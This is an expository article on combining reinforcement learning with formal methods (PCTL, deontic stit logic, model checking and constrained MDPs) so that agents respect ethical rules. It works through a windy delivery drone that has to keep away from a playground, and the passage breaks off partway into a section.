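# Using reinforcement learning and formal methods to train agents that respect ethical guidelines or population preferences

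## Policies, specifications and where ethical requirements come from

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it comes to favour actions that lead to more reward. Engineers have used the method to train robots, game-playing programs and language models.

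A reinforcement learning agent optimises only its reward, so a rule that the reward leaves out does not affect its behaviour. A delivery drone rewarded for speed will carry a hazardous load over a children's playground if that is the shortest route. Researchers who want to prevent this have turned to formal methods, mathematical techniques that computer scientists first developed to prove software correct. Formal methods provide a precise language for stating requirements, and algorithms that test whether a system meets them. Combining them with reinforcement learning offers ways to produce an agent that respects an ethical guideline or a population's preferences, and to check that it does.

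### Models, policies and the learning loop

Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) defines an MDP as a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for entering each state. The definition also includes a labelling function, which gives the basic facts that hold in each state. For the drone, a state might be a square on the city map, with labels such as "playground" or "hospital". People write the rules in terms of these labels, while the optimiser works on the rewards.

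The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Ethical rules often depend on past events, such as whether the drone has already flown over the playground today, and the state then has to include the relevant history.

At each time step of reinforcement learning, the agent receives the current state from the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this loop as the central picture of the field. Through repeated steps, the agent improves its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the possible actions, such as 0.3 for going left and 0.7 for going straight on.

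Once the policy is fixed, the agent has no choices left to make, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a system that moves from state to state by chance alone. This matters for checking because, in a Markov chain, an event such as "the drone reaches the playground" has a definite probability that an algorithm can compute.

The measure of a policy's success is its utility, the expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted:

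V(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s

Here E is the average over possible random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward twenty steps away is multiplied by about 0.36. In work on ethical agents, the reward normally encodes only the task, such as getting the load to the hospital quickly, and is then called the mission reward.

### Learning a policy, computing one and checking one

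If the designer knows the whole MDP, including its transition probabilities, trial and error is unnecessary. A classical algorithm, value iteration, starts with a guess at the value of every state. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with that state's reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state under the best action. The guesses converge on the optimal values, which determine the best action in each state.

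A reinforcement learning agent does not have the transition probabilities. It sees only the transitions its own actions produce, and it usually has to discover the rewards as well. Model-based algorithms use this experience to estimate a model and plan with it, while model-free algorithms adjust the policy directly (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026).

Control synthesis, like value iteration, starts from a known model, but it also takes a specification, which is a requirement on behaviour written in a formal language. It outputs a policy that satisfies the specification. *Formal Synthesis of Controllers for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Yin, Gao and Yu, 2024) contrasts synthesis with verification, which checks an existing controller. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023), verification returns either confirmation that the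 specification is met or example runs that break it, whereas synthesis returns either a strategy or evidence that no strategy can satisfy the specification.

Model checking is the standard verification method. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces its use on probabilistic systems to the 1980s, when researchers wanted to prove that randomised algorithms were correct. To find the probability that the drone ever reaches the playground, a model checker assigns 1 to every playground state and 0 to every state from which the playground is unreachable. Each remaining state's value is the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities, which gives one linear equation per state. The checker solves these equations and compares the value at the starting state with the limit in the rule. General-purpose tools such as PRISM and Storm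 do this, and researchers have applied the method to models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion states.

In an MDP, the probability depends on the policy, so it has a smallest and a largest value over all policies. The smallest is useful to know before training starts. If even the most careful policy reaches the playground with probability 0.05, no policy can satisfy a rule that limits this probability to 0.01.

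Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe a recent shift, most visible in robotics, from checking fixed systems to synthesising policies from a specification. Much of the work on ethical agents combines these approaches. An agent learns a policy from reward, a model checker tests it, and an algorithm repairs the policy if it fails.

### Reading a specification

Temporal logics are languages for statements about time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not": G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". Some authors write a box for G and a diamond for F. Two examples, close to those in the surveys by Wongpiromsarn's and Yin's groups, show how the formulas read:

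- G (slow_zone → speed ≤ limit): "at every moment, if the car is in a reduced-speed zone, its speed is at or below the limit."
- F goal ∧ G ¬bad: "eventually the robot reaches the goal, and it never enters a bad region." Roboticists call this a reach-avoid task.

An LTL formula is true or false of a single run of the system. When wind or sensor error can push the agent off course, some runs may fail whatever the policy, and the designer needs to speak about how many. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) does this by putting a threshold in front of the temporal statement. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2024), in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a formula of this sort for a drone with a biohazardous load:

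- P≥0.75 [¬F playground]: "with probability at least 0.75, the drone never reaches the playground."

They make the requirement probabilistic because uncertainty in the environment could make an absolute ban unachievable. Makarova and Abbas concede that numbers like 0.75 can look arbitrary, but reply that in engineering practice they often derive from component failure rates and a broader argument about acceptable risk. That reasoning works for a brake or a rotor, but for a playground somebody still has to decide what risk is acceptable to the children's families, which failure rates cannot determine.

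### Obligation, permission and prohibition

Temporal formulas describe what happens over time, while ethical rules concern what ought to happen. The philosopher Georg von Wright formalized deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, in 1951. Obligation is the basic notion, so an act is forbidden if one is obliged not to do it, and permitted if one is not obliged to refrain from it.

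Shea-Blymyer (2021), in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*, explains with a stop sign why a separate logic is useful. Suppose a designer writes the norm as a necessity: in every possible world, the car stops at the sign. A world in which the car fails to stop then does not exist in the model, so a violation is inconceivable. Real norms are violable. A car with failed brakes breaks the rule, and the rule still applies to it. LTL has a similar limitation, since it draws no line between what the agent does and what it should do. (Confusingly, LTL specialists use "obligation formula" for a combination of "always" and "eventually" statements that has nothing to do with duty.)

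A system of rules needs to cover what happens after a rule is broken. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a duty that applies because another duty has been broken. In the standard example, a holiday cottage must not have a fence, but if it has one, the fence must be white. In von Wright's original deontic logic, the natural formalisation of these rules becomes contradictory as soon as somebody builds a fence.

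Rules can also conflict. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues found an example in Singapore's driving handbooks, where one handbook suggests a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle and another prohibits crossing a solid double white line. When a car is illegally parked in a narrow lane beside such a line, drivers cannot pass it without breaking one of these rules. A synthesis algorithm given both rules and the goal of passing as hard requirements will find no policy that satisfies them all. One remedy is to make a rule defeasible, so that its conclusion holds unless a stronger conflicting rule applies, but someone then has to rank the rules.

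### Guidelines and preferences

An ethical requirement can come from a guideline stated in advance, such as a statute, a hospital's safety policy or a professional code. It can also come from the preferences of a population, which the designer gathers and combines. Shea-Blymyer reports a similar distinction between regulatory norms, which an authority determines, and social norms, which the members of a society agree on, often without saying so.

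Guidelines and preferences call for different work. A guideline is a text, and the difficulty is translating it into precise terms, such as which states count as "near a playground" and what "avoid" permits. Preferences come as data, such as votes, survey answers, choices between options or recorded behaviour. People disagree, so the designer needs a rule for combining many answers into one requirement, and different rules give different results. The designer can also skip writing an explicit requirement and let the agent learn norms from examples, for instance by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed conduct. Shea-Blymyer objects that norms learned this way are hard to enforce directly, and that there is no clear method for predicting how a change in the training data would change them.

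### Three places to put a requirement

Whatever its origin, a requirement can enter the system through the reward, a constraint on the search for a policy, or a filter on the agent's actions.

Changing the reward is the easiest approach, because every reinforcement learning algorithm already accepts one. The designer subtracts a penalty whenever the agent does something wrong. A variant, multi-objective reinforcement learning, keeps several rewards separate, such as one for the task and one for ethics, and looks for Pareto-optimal policies, which cannot improve on one objective without doing worse on another. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues) sets out to specify exactly what must be true of a goal for the hypothesis to hold.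 *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that the simplest kind of reward, which depends only on the state and action and stays the same over time, cannot express a family of useful problems that includes maximisation under constraints.

A constraint keeps the mission reward as it is and restricts which policies are admissible. The textbook form is the constrained MDP, which maximises utility while keeping the expected discounted sum of some cost at or below a limit d. A constraint can also be a formula. Shea-Blymyer, Makarova and Abbas look for the highest-utility policy that satisfies a PCTL statement. The two forms differ because PCTL does not discount. With γ = 0.95 again, a policy that enters the playground at step twenty with probability 0.4 has a discounted cost of about 0.14. That is within a limit of 0.2, although two flights in five go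 over the playground.

A filter, usually called a shield, sits between the agent and its environment and blocks actions that would violate a specification. It can operate during training, in use or both, and it changes neither the reward nor the search.

### Two routes to the hospital

An example with invented numbers shows how these options differ. A drone can take a direct route with utility 8, which crosses a playground with probability 0.4, or a detour with utility 5, which crosses it with probability 0.05. No trip crosses more than once. The rule, written P≤0.2 [F playground] in PCTL, allows a crossing probability of at most 0.2.

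No per-crossing penalty c in the reward makes the optimal policy land reliably on a crossing probability of 0.2, the most the rule allows. The direct route is worth 8 − 0.4c and the detour 5 − 0.05c, so the detour is better once c exceeds 3/0.35, or about 8.57. Below that value, the drone always flies direct and crosses with probability 0.4, twice the limit. Above it, the drone always takes the detour and crosses with probability 0.05, a quarter of the limit.

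If the rule is imposed as a constraint and the drone can randomise, flying direct with probability q gives a crossing probability of 0.05 + 0.35q. This reaches the limit of 0.2 at q = 0.15/0.35, about 0.43. The drone's utility is then 5 + 3q, about 6.29, which is the best any policy can do within the rule. If the drone may use only deterministic policies, the rule excludes the direct route, so the drone takes the detour, with utility 5. A filter that blocks any route with a crossing probability above 0.2 gives the same result.

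Giving the drone an ordinary reward with the right penalty does not reliably produce the optimal policy under the constraint. The right penalty is 8.57, but at that value both routes, and every mixture of them, have the same penalised value of about 4.57. An algorithm that maximises the penalised reward may therefore return any of these policies, including the one that always flies direct. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls the belief that choosing the right penalty is enough the scalarization fallacy. It fails because some constrained MDPs have only stochastic optimal policies, whereas every ordinary MDP has a deterministic one. In a two-state example from the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), the agent earns +1 for moving right under one reward and −1 under a second, whose average must not fall below zero. If the agent starts on the left three times in four, the best policy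 stays put with probability 2/3.

The usual technique for constrained problems adjusts the penalty during training. It goes by the name of Lagrangian relaxation, and *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives its standard form:

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J(π) − λ( C(π) − d )

J is the utility of the policy π, C its expected cost, d the limit and λ the adjustable penalty. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating λ, which rises when C exceeds d and falls when C is below d. For the drone, suppose each policy update finds the best route for the current λ. Each round on the direct route raises λ in proportion to 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, and each round on the detour lowers it in proportion to 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. These changes cancel out when there are three direct rounds for every four detours. Averaged over training,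 the drone therefore takes the direct route in the correct share of rounds, 0.43, but the policy at any one moment still chooses only one route. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) and the ReLOAD paper both aim for algorithms whose final policy solves the problem, not just the average.

If the model is known, linear programming is a cleaner way to get the mixture. A policy's occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, the policy visits each state-action pair. Utility and any discounted cost are linear in this measure, so finding the best stochastic policy is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. If the policy must be deterministic, even deciding whether any policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, which means that no efficient general method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

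There are still reasons to insist on a deterministic policy. If a parent asks why the drone crossed the playground this morning, "the random number generator chose the direct route" is a poor answer. The 2020 post raises this objection for websites and self-driving cars, and notes that carefully controlled pseudorandom numbers would help with reproducibility but not with accountability or explainability. The drone's mixed policy also satisfies the rule only at the start of the trip, before the random choice. On the 43 per cent of trips that go direct, the children below face a risk of 0.4, twice the limit. By choosing where to evaluate the formula, the designer decides whether the rule applies to the trip as planned or as flown, which is an ethical decision. Refusing to randomise lowers utility by 1.29 here, which seems acceptable for a drone near a playground but might not be for a recommendation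 system.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue more generally for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning. They prove that the same kind of jump occurs when minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit between 0 and 1. With a penalty coefficient below 1, the solution is at sin x = 1, as if there were no limit; above 1, it is at sin x = 0. No coefficient puts it at the limit. Their argument about accountability applies directly to ethical rules. An outsider can check and dispute a limit of "at most 0.2", and raising it to 0.3 is a visible change. Lowering a penalty coefficient from 9 to 8 also relaxes the drone's rule, but it can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues limit their claim to non-negotiable requirements and allow that penalties or multi-objective methods may suit soft preferences better.

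That limit roughly matches the difference between guidelines and preferences. A population's views often come as trade-offs, which a penalty can express. Suppose three residents put the harm of a crossing at 5, 5 and 20 units of utility, so that two of them prefer the direct route. Averaging their figures gives a penalty of 10, which is above the 8.57 threshold, so the drone takes the detour. Under a majority vote it flies direct, which breaks the 0.2 rule if the city has one.

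### What a guarantee depends on

A model checker can certify that the drone's policy meets the formula, whichever method produced the policy. The certificate is a theorem about the MDP, and as Wongpiromsarn and colleagues write, provable guarantees "relate to the model and not the actual system". If the direct route crosses the playground with probability 0.5 instead of 0.4, the mixed policy has a true crossing probability of about 0.24 and breaks the rule, even though the proof is valid. A designer who suspects such an error can use an uncertain or robust model, which replaces single probabilities with ranges. A policy that must satisfy the rule even at 0.5 flies direct only a third of the time, for a utility of 6.

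The guarantee depends just as much on the labels and on choosing the right formula. If the city builds a new playground and the map is not updated, the states there will not carry the label "playground", and the model checker's result will not change. The formula P≤0.2 [F playground] treats an empty playground at midnight the same as a full one at noon, and it does not restrict entering a crowded schoolyard next door.

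Guarantees are weaker still when the agent has to learn in an environment that nobody has modelled. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) shows that, for "eventually" and "never" goals, a learner cannot guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a finite number of interactions. Suppose a state has two actions. One leads to a safe goal with a tiny probability p, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise nothing happens. The agent does not know which action is which. After N attempts, the chance that it has reached either the goal or the trap is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a thousand attempts and p at one in a million, that is about 0.1 per cent, and for any N there is a p small enough to make it negligible.

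Extra knowledge restores the guarantee. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) surveys earlier methods that assume, for instance, that the designer knows which transitions are possible, knows the smallest non-zero transition probability, or has a simulator that can sample from the system. Restricting the formulas also restores it. Yang and colleagues prove that any formula whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps is learnable, which covers "stay out of the playground for the next two hundred steps" but not "never enter the playground".

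## A delivery drone: stating an obligation and checking a policy against it

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas test their approach on a drone that carries biohazardous material across a city to a hospital in high winds. The city is a small grid with a start, a hospital, a playground and a checkpoint. In each square the drone can try to move up, down, left or right, and the move succeeds 70 per cent of the time. When it fails, the wind pushes the drone in one of the other three directions. Each of these has a 10 per cent chance in *Adapting to Ethical and Social Norms in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Abbas, Shea-Blymyer and Shrestha, 2024). A move into a wall or a closed square leaves the drone where it was.

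The drone earns 10 points at the hospital, where it stays once it has arrived, and loses 1 point in every other square. The loss penalizes flying and delay in reaching the hospital. The best policy under these rewards takes the shortest route and has almost no chance of avoiding the playground. Avoiding the playground makes the trip almost twice as long, even in the best case.

The rule that Shea-Blymyer and Abbas want the drone to follow is:

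⊗[drone s-stit: P≥0.75 [G ¬playground]]

The inner part is the PCTL formula that limits the risk of entering the playground. The outer part, ⊗[… s-stit: …], means that the drone ought to see to it that the formula is true.

### Why write an obligation

A designer could subtract points for entering the playground, but it is hard to choose a penalty that meets a given limit. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also object that the balance between rewards and penalties becomes more arbitrary with each moral dilemma added. A logical obligation stays clear to anyone who can read the notation.

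Makarova and Abbas illustrate the difficulty with a home care robot that reminds an elderly person to take medication, helps with the shower and makes breakfast. A reward for finishing quickly is easy to write. But on most days breakfast should follow the shower, and medication should follow breakfast except on fasting days. The robot may also let the person linger over coffee. A designer who tries to combine all of this with the reward for speed in one number can easily make mistakes.

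These arguments favour a formula over a penalty. The formula also needs an "ought" in front of it because, as the stop sign illustrates, an agent may have an obligation and fail to meet it, for example because its training stopped too early, and a designer needs to detect that failure. In a doctoral dissertation, Neufeld argues that most attempts to build ethical agents with reinforcement learning ignore the peculiarities of reasoning about norms, and that constraints written in LTL have the same problem.

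### Histories, actions and "sees to it that"

The logic behind the ⊗ is Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU). *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) introduced it for agents that act in an MDP. EAU is a stit logic, short for "sees to it that", and is based on John Horty's Dominance Act Utilitarianism, which has no probabilities. In Horty's logic, one action dominates another only if its outcomes are at least as good whatever the other agents do. In a high wind, even a sensible move can turn out badly, so this test rarely ranks one action above another. EAU compares expected values instead. The "utilitarianism" in both names refers only to the utilities that each logic attaches to possible futures, and neither logic assumes that utilitarianism is the right theory of ethics.

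EAU starts by unrolling the MDP into a tree. The root is the start of the trip, and each node, called a moment, is one visit to one state. If the wind blows the drone back to a square it has already left, the second visit is a new moment. A history is one complete branch of the tree, representing one way the whole trip could go. Its value is the discounted sum of the rewards along it.

An action, written K, is the set of histories that remain possible after the agent takes it. If the drone tries to go left at the start, K contains the histories in which it goes left and those in which the wind blows it elsewhere. The agent sees to it that a statement A is true if A holds on every history in the action it takes.

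This standard is demanding, and in wind the drone can guarantee hardly anything. The PCTL formula makes the standard usable by letting the drone guarantee a probability. Although the drone cannot guarantee that it will stay out of the playground, it can guarantee at least a 0.75 probability of doing so.

To say what the agent ought to do, EAU ranks the actions at a moment m by their quality:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′|m) · max Q(K′)

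The sum runs over the moments m′ that can follow K, and the maximum over the actions K′ available at each m′. At the last choice, an action's quality is the probability-weighted average value of its histories. An action is optimal if no other action at that moment has a higher quality. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

When the value of a history is its discounted reward, these qualities match those used in reinforcement learning. The tree and the MDP then have the same optimal actions, which a standard algorithm such as value iteration can find.

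### A small tree

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate the definitions with a tree of five histories. At the first moment, m, the agent chooses K1 or K2. K1 always leads to a second moment, m′, where the agent chooses K3 or K4. The letters A, B, H and T stand for arbitrary facts.

| Choice at m | Choice at m′ | History | Probability | Value | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | K3 | h1 | 1.0 | 7 | A |
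| K1 | K4 | h2 | 0.7 | 8 | B, H |
| K1 | K4 | h3 | 0.3 | 4 | B, T |
| K2 | none | h4 | 0.5 | 10 | B, H |
| K2 | none | h5 | 0.5 | 5 | B, T |

The calculation starts at the later moment:

- Q(K3) = 7.0
- Q(K4) = 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8
- Q(K1) = 1.0 × max(7.0, 6.8) = 7.0
- Q(K2) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

K2 is the only optimal action at m. Both of its histories contain B, so the agent ought to see to it that B. H holds on only one of them, so the agent is not obligated to bring about H. It is obligated to bring about P≥0.5[H], because K2 gives H a probability of exactly 0.5.

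Now suppose the agent takes K1 by mistake. At m′ the optimal action is K3, which brings about A and rules out B. The agent could still secure B by choosing K4, whose expected value is 0.2 lower, but its obligation is now to bring about A. Its earlier obligation to bring about B does not affect what it ought to do next.

In the 2022 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove some general laws that follow from the definition. If an agent ought to ensure something, it can ensure it. An agent ought to ensure A and B together exactly when it ought to ensure A and ought to ensure B. It cannot be obligated to ensure A and also obligated to ensure not-A. Anything certain to be true is obligatory, so the drone "ought" to begin at its starting square.

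The example is presented as a moral conflict between hospital patients and children, but EAU does not allow conflicting obligations. It derives all of an agent's duties from one ranking of actions, so it cannot represent the conflict as a clash between two duties. Shea-Blymyer had already listed the absence of true dilemmas as a weakness of the parent logic. Defeasible rules are a possible remedy, but Shea-Blymyer doubts that weighting the duties would help a logic that already ranks outcomes.

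### From the next action to the whole policy

The definition so far concerns a single choice. If h1 had a value of 10 instead of 7, Q(K1) would be 10 and K1 would be optimal. An agent that kept acting well would then choose K3 and bring about A. But K1 does not guarantee A, because it also contains h2 and h3, in which the agent chooses K4 next. So under this one-step definition, the agent has no obligation to bring about A.

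This leaves the drone with almost no interesting obligations. Its first action guarantees little about the trip, because whichever square it enters first, it could still turn towards the playground later.

The 2024 paper therefore adds a strategic version that refers to whole policies. [α s-stit: A] means that agent α has some policy that guarantees A, which is a claim about ability. ⊗[α s-stit: A] means that every optimal policy guarantees A. When h1 has value 10, the only optimal policy is K1 followed by K3, which produces the single history h1, so the agent has a strategic obligation to bring about A. With the original values, the optimal policy chooses K2, and the obligation is to bring about B.

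### The checking algorithm

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's checker takes an MDP, a starting state and an obligation. It uses value iteration to find the optimal policy, then deletes the transitions of every action the policy does not choose, which leaves a Markov chain. The checker passes the chain and the PCTL formula to Storm. If Storm finds that the formula holds, the agent has the obligation.

The optimal policy for the windy drone's mission reward does not satisfy the formula, which requires a probability of at least 0.75. The policy's probability is close to zero. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas respond by changing the policy and leaving the reward as it is.

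The checker computes the optimal policy itself, so it tests the reward and the model, but a neural network trained on the same reward may behave differently. To test the trained agent, a designer can replace the policy from value iteration with the agent's policy and run Storm on the resulting chain. This is ordinary probabilistic model checking and does not need the ⊗. Running both checks helps locate the fault, since the training went wrong if only the trained policy fails, whereas better training will not help if the optimal policy fails.

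To test whether the checker could handle a larger problem, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used cart-pole, a standard task in which a cart on a track must keep a hinged pole upright. They approximated the system with a table built from recorded runs of a random policy. The table had 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state and more than three million transitions. They labelled the states by pole angle and cart position, each divided into five bands, and wrote 20 PCTL formulas about these bands.

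In the seven rows the authors print, checking an obligation took between 21 and 25 seconds on a laptop processor. Checking the plain strategic statement, that some policy guarantees the formula, took longer. They report 47 to 60 seconds, although one row shows 63. They attribute the difference to model size, since fixing the optimal policy cuts the model to fewer than 200,000 transitions.

The test shows that the method is practical for models of this size, but the test has no ethical content, and the paper gives running times without listing which obligations held. A model with 50,000 states is also not large for a real drone. A square kilometre divided into ten-metre squares, with five flying heights, has that many before the model includes wind, battery or cargo.

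### When the drone breaks a rule

Dominance Act Utilitarianism can handle the case of a holiday cottage that must not have a fence but, if it has one, must have a white one. Shea-Blymyer gives the cottage a value of 9 without a fence, 8 with a white fence and 7 with any other fence. The best outcome has no fence, so there ought to be none. Among the histories that contain a fence, the best has a white one, so if there is a fence, it ought to be white. Both duties hold without contradiction. The treatment fails if every history contains a fence, because whatever is certain is obligatory, and the owner then ought both to have a fence and not to have one.

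The 2022 version of EAU has no such conditional obligation. The 2024 paper instead uses the implication that if the agent ought to ensure A, and A does not happen, then it ought to ensure B. For example, if a robot ought to keep the medicine cabinet full and the cabinet is not full, it ought to place an order.

A high reward at the checkpoint obliges the drone to reach it with probability at least 0.7. If the drone slips north towards the playground, it has a secondary obligation to return to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. To check this, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced the drone one square north and ran the checker from there. Abbas and colleagues report that the check succeeded. The same procedure works for other rules, by finding the states that would indicate a violation and testing the secondary obligation from each.

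The example does not quite contain a violation, however. The primary duty is to have at least a 0.7 chance of reaching the checkpoint, and a drone with that chance can still slip north through bad luck without breaking any duty. The checked formula uses "north" where the general pattern has "A does not happen". The check establishes that an optimal drone placed in the northern square will probably go back to the start. This tells us something useful about its recovery, but it would be equally true if the drone had never had a duty to reach the checkpoint. The agent that wrongly takes K1 in the small tree is a better case of broken duty, and there the new obligation works against the old one.

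### One optimal policy or all of them

A strategic obligation is what every optimal policy guarantees, but the checker tests only one optimal policy. For simplicity, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that the optimal policy is unique and enforce this with a tie-breaking rule. They note that a modified algorithm could check all the optimal policies.

The gap matters when the tied policies differ ethically. In the earlier example of a drone with two routes to the hospital, a penalty of about 8.57 per crossing makes the direct route and the detour equally good. The direct route is then optimal but breaks the limit of 0.2, so by the definition the drone has no obligation to respect the limit. If the tie-breaking rule selects the detour, the checker reports that the drone does have this obligation, even though an agent trained on the same reward could settle on the direct route.

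Only a "yes" can be wrong, and a designer would rely on a "yes". If the selected policy fails the formula, then not all optimal policies satisfy it, so "no" is the correct answer.

Ties do occur in small models. In a six-state robot grid, Makarova and Abbas searched by brute force for the best policy satisfying a given formula and found two, which assign different actions to one state. Both reach the target with the same probability, so the tie was harmless.

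In a seemingly simple repair, the algorithm could keep every optimal action, delete the others and pass the smaller MDP to Storm. When an MDP still contains choices, a PCTL statement such as P≥0.75 is true only if it holds under every remaining policy, as the definition requires. In the two-route example, Storm would find a crossing probability as high as 0.4 and return false.

Near-ties are harder to deal with because the problem lies in the definition. Lowering the value of h5 in the small tree from 5 to 3.9 reduces Q(K2) to 6.95, just below the 7.0 of K1, and the agent's strategic obligation switches from B to A. If the designer chose the 5 by feel, the obligation is no better justified than that choice.

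### Obligations from a bad reward

The deeper objection is that a logic that derives obligations from utility will derive bad obligations from a bad reward. In the windy drone example, the optimal policy under the mission reward almost always enters the playground. By definition, the drone then has a strategic obligation to see to it that P≥0.9[F playground], which means it ought to fly over the children with probability at least 0.9.

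The drone's obligation to cross the playground is less absurd given how Shea-Blymyer and Abbas define obligation in their 2022 paper. To prove that an agent has an obligation is to prove that, by acting optimally, it is seeking to bring about a certain state of affairs. They hold that every choice of utility function embeds ethical and social values, and they want to make those values explicit. A designer might expect a nurse robot to have an obligation to help a patient, and be surprised to find that it also has one to speed away afterwards some of the time. The drone's obligation likewise shows that its reward is badly designed.

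Such surprises are hard to find because an agent has a vast number of obligations and most are trivial. Listing even short ones can produce more than 100,000 formulas. The 2022 paper therefore includes a search tool that learns from a person's ratings which formulas to show next. Four computer science graduate students tried it on a grid with a cliff, rating 10 random formulas and then doing 20 rounds of search. In a final mixed set, they rated the tool's formulas 66 out of 100 for interest on average, compared with about 13 for random ones. This is an early result, as there were only four participants, all familiar with formal logic, and the grid had no ethical content.

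In the diagnostic sense, it is false that the drone ought to avoid the playground, so that sense cannot support the rule. The 2024 paper instead treats the rule as a requirement given to the design team, and calls such ethical obligations non-negotiable. The same symbol therefore covers both what the reward commits the agent to and what people demand of it.

Makarova and Abbas try to reconcile the drone's mission with its obligation by positing a second reward. The explicit reward, R, encodes the mission. The obligation corresponds to an implicit "deontic" reward, R_d, and the agent satisfies the obligation by acting optimally under R_d. Among all the policies that are best under R_d, the agent must find the one that earns the most under R. The drone ought to avoid the playground because doing so is optimal under R_d, whatever it earns under R. Nobody has to write R_d down, and their algorithm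 never uses it.

Researchers have proved that rewards attached to single steps cannot capture some requirements in LTL. Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of PCTL, although this is not known. If so, the deontic utility has to belong to whole histories, and assigning it requires a criterion for which histories get a high one. That criterion would have to be a logical statement of the rule. The definition would then be circular, because the best histories are those with the highest utility, and utility is assigned according to which histories are best. They concede that this circularity seems to make the deontic utility unnecessary, contrary to the basic premise of stit logics that obligations derive from utilities.

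Probability thresholds add a further difficulty if the drone can randomise. In the two-route example, the detour satisfies the limit of 0.2, and so does a policy that flies direct 40 per cent of the time, with a crossing probability of 0.19. If both are optimal under some deontic utility, they have equal expected utility. The mixed policy's expected utility is a weighted average of the two routes' expected utilities, so the direct route must have the same expected utility and also be optimal, although it breaks the rule. No utility over histories therefore makes exactly the rule-abiding policies optimal here. Makarova and Abbas consider only deterministic policies, which avoids the problem in this example because the drone then has just two policies to compare.

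Related logics derive obligations from other sources, but someone still has to supply those sources. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, base obligations on the expected utility of actions given the agent's beliefs, so mistaken beliefs can change what the agent ought to do. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) gives every possible world a desirability value and defines the right action as the one with the highest expected "deontic value". This amounts to writing down the second reward, and somebody has to choose the values. Scheutz and Little let the agent learn what is obligatory or permitted from expert demonstrations, which shifts the authority to the experts.

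For a rule like the drone's, it seems simpler to say that the obligation comes from people and that the PCTL formula records it. Little of the engineering depends on deriving the obligation from utility instead. Makarova and Abbas note that their main theorem does not use the stit machinery, and the 2024 checker uses only value iteration and Storm. The derivation is still useful in debugging, for working out what a reward will lead an agent to do.

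### Who sets the threshold

In the experiments, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas set the threshold at 0.75. They write that in practice it should come from a risk analysis and reflect how much risk stakeholders are willing to accept. But the stakeholders include both the patients waiting for the delivery and the parents at the playground, who would probably choose different thresholds, and the logic has no means of combining their choices.

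The choice of threshold makes a large difference. In the windy grid, the most careful policy avoids the playground with probability 0.998. With ten deliveries a day, it would cross the playground about seven times a year, while a policy that just meets the 0.75 rule would cross it about 900 times. The drone can meet any threshold between 0.75 and 0.998.

The wind does set an upper limit, and EAU handles that limit in a troubling way. No policy in this grid can satisfy a rule of 0.999, so the rule cannot be an obligation, because ought implies can. If stronger wind lowered the best achievable figure to 0.7, the obligation at 0.75 would also disappear. A person in charge of the drone would conclude that it should not fly that day, but the MDP has only the four moves and no action for staying on the ground. Adding a grounding action would make the 0.75 rule achievable in any weather.

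## The same drone: changing the policy until it meets the obligation

In the windy grid, the policy that earns the most mission reward breaks the rule P≥0.75[G ¬playground]. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas repair the policy without changing the reward, so a designer can score the repaired policy with the original reward and see how much mission reward the drone loses by following the rule.

The problem is to find

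max over π of V_π(s₀), subject to s₀ ⊨_π P≥0.75[G ¬playground]

Here s₀ is the starting square and V_π(s₀) is the utility of policy π from there. The condition after "subject to" requires the formula to hold at the start when the drone follows π. A policy that meets this condition is called feasible.

### Why an ordinary constrained MDP does not fit

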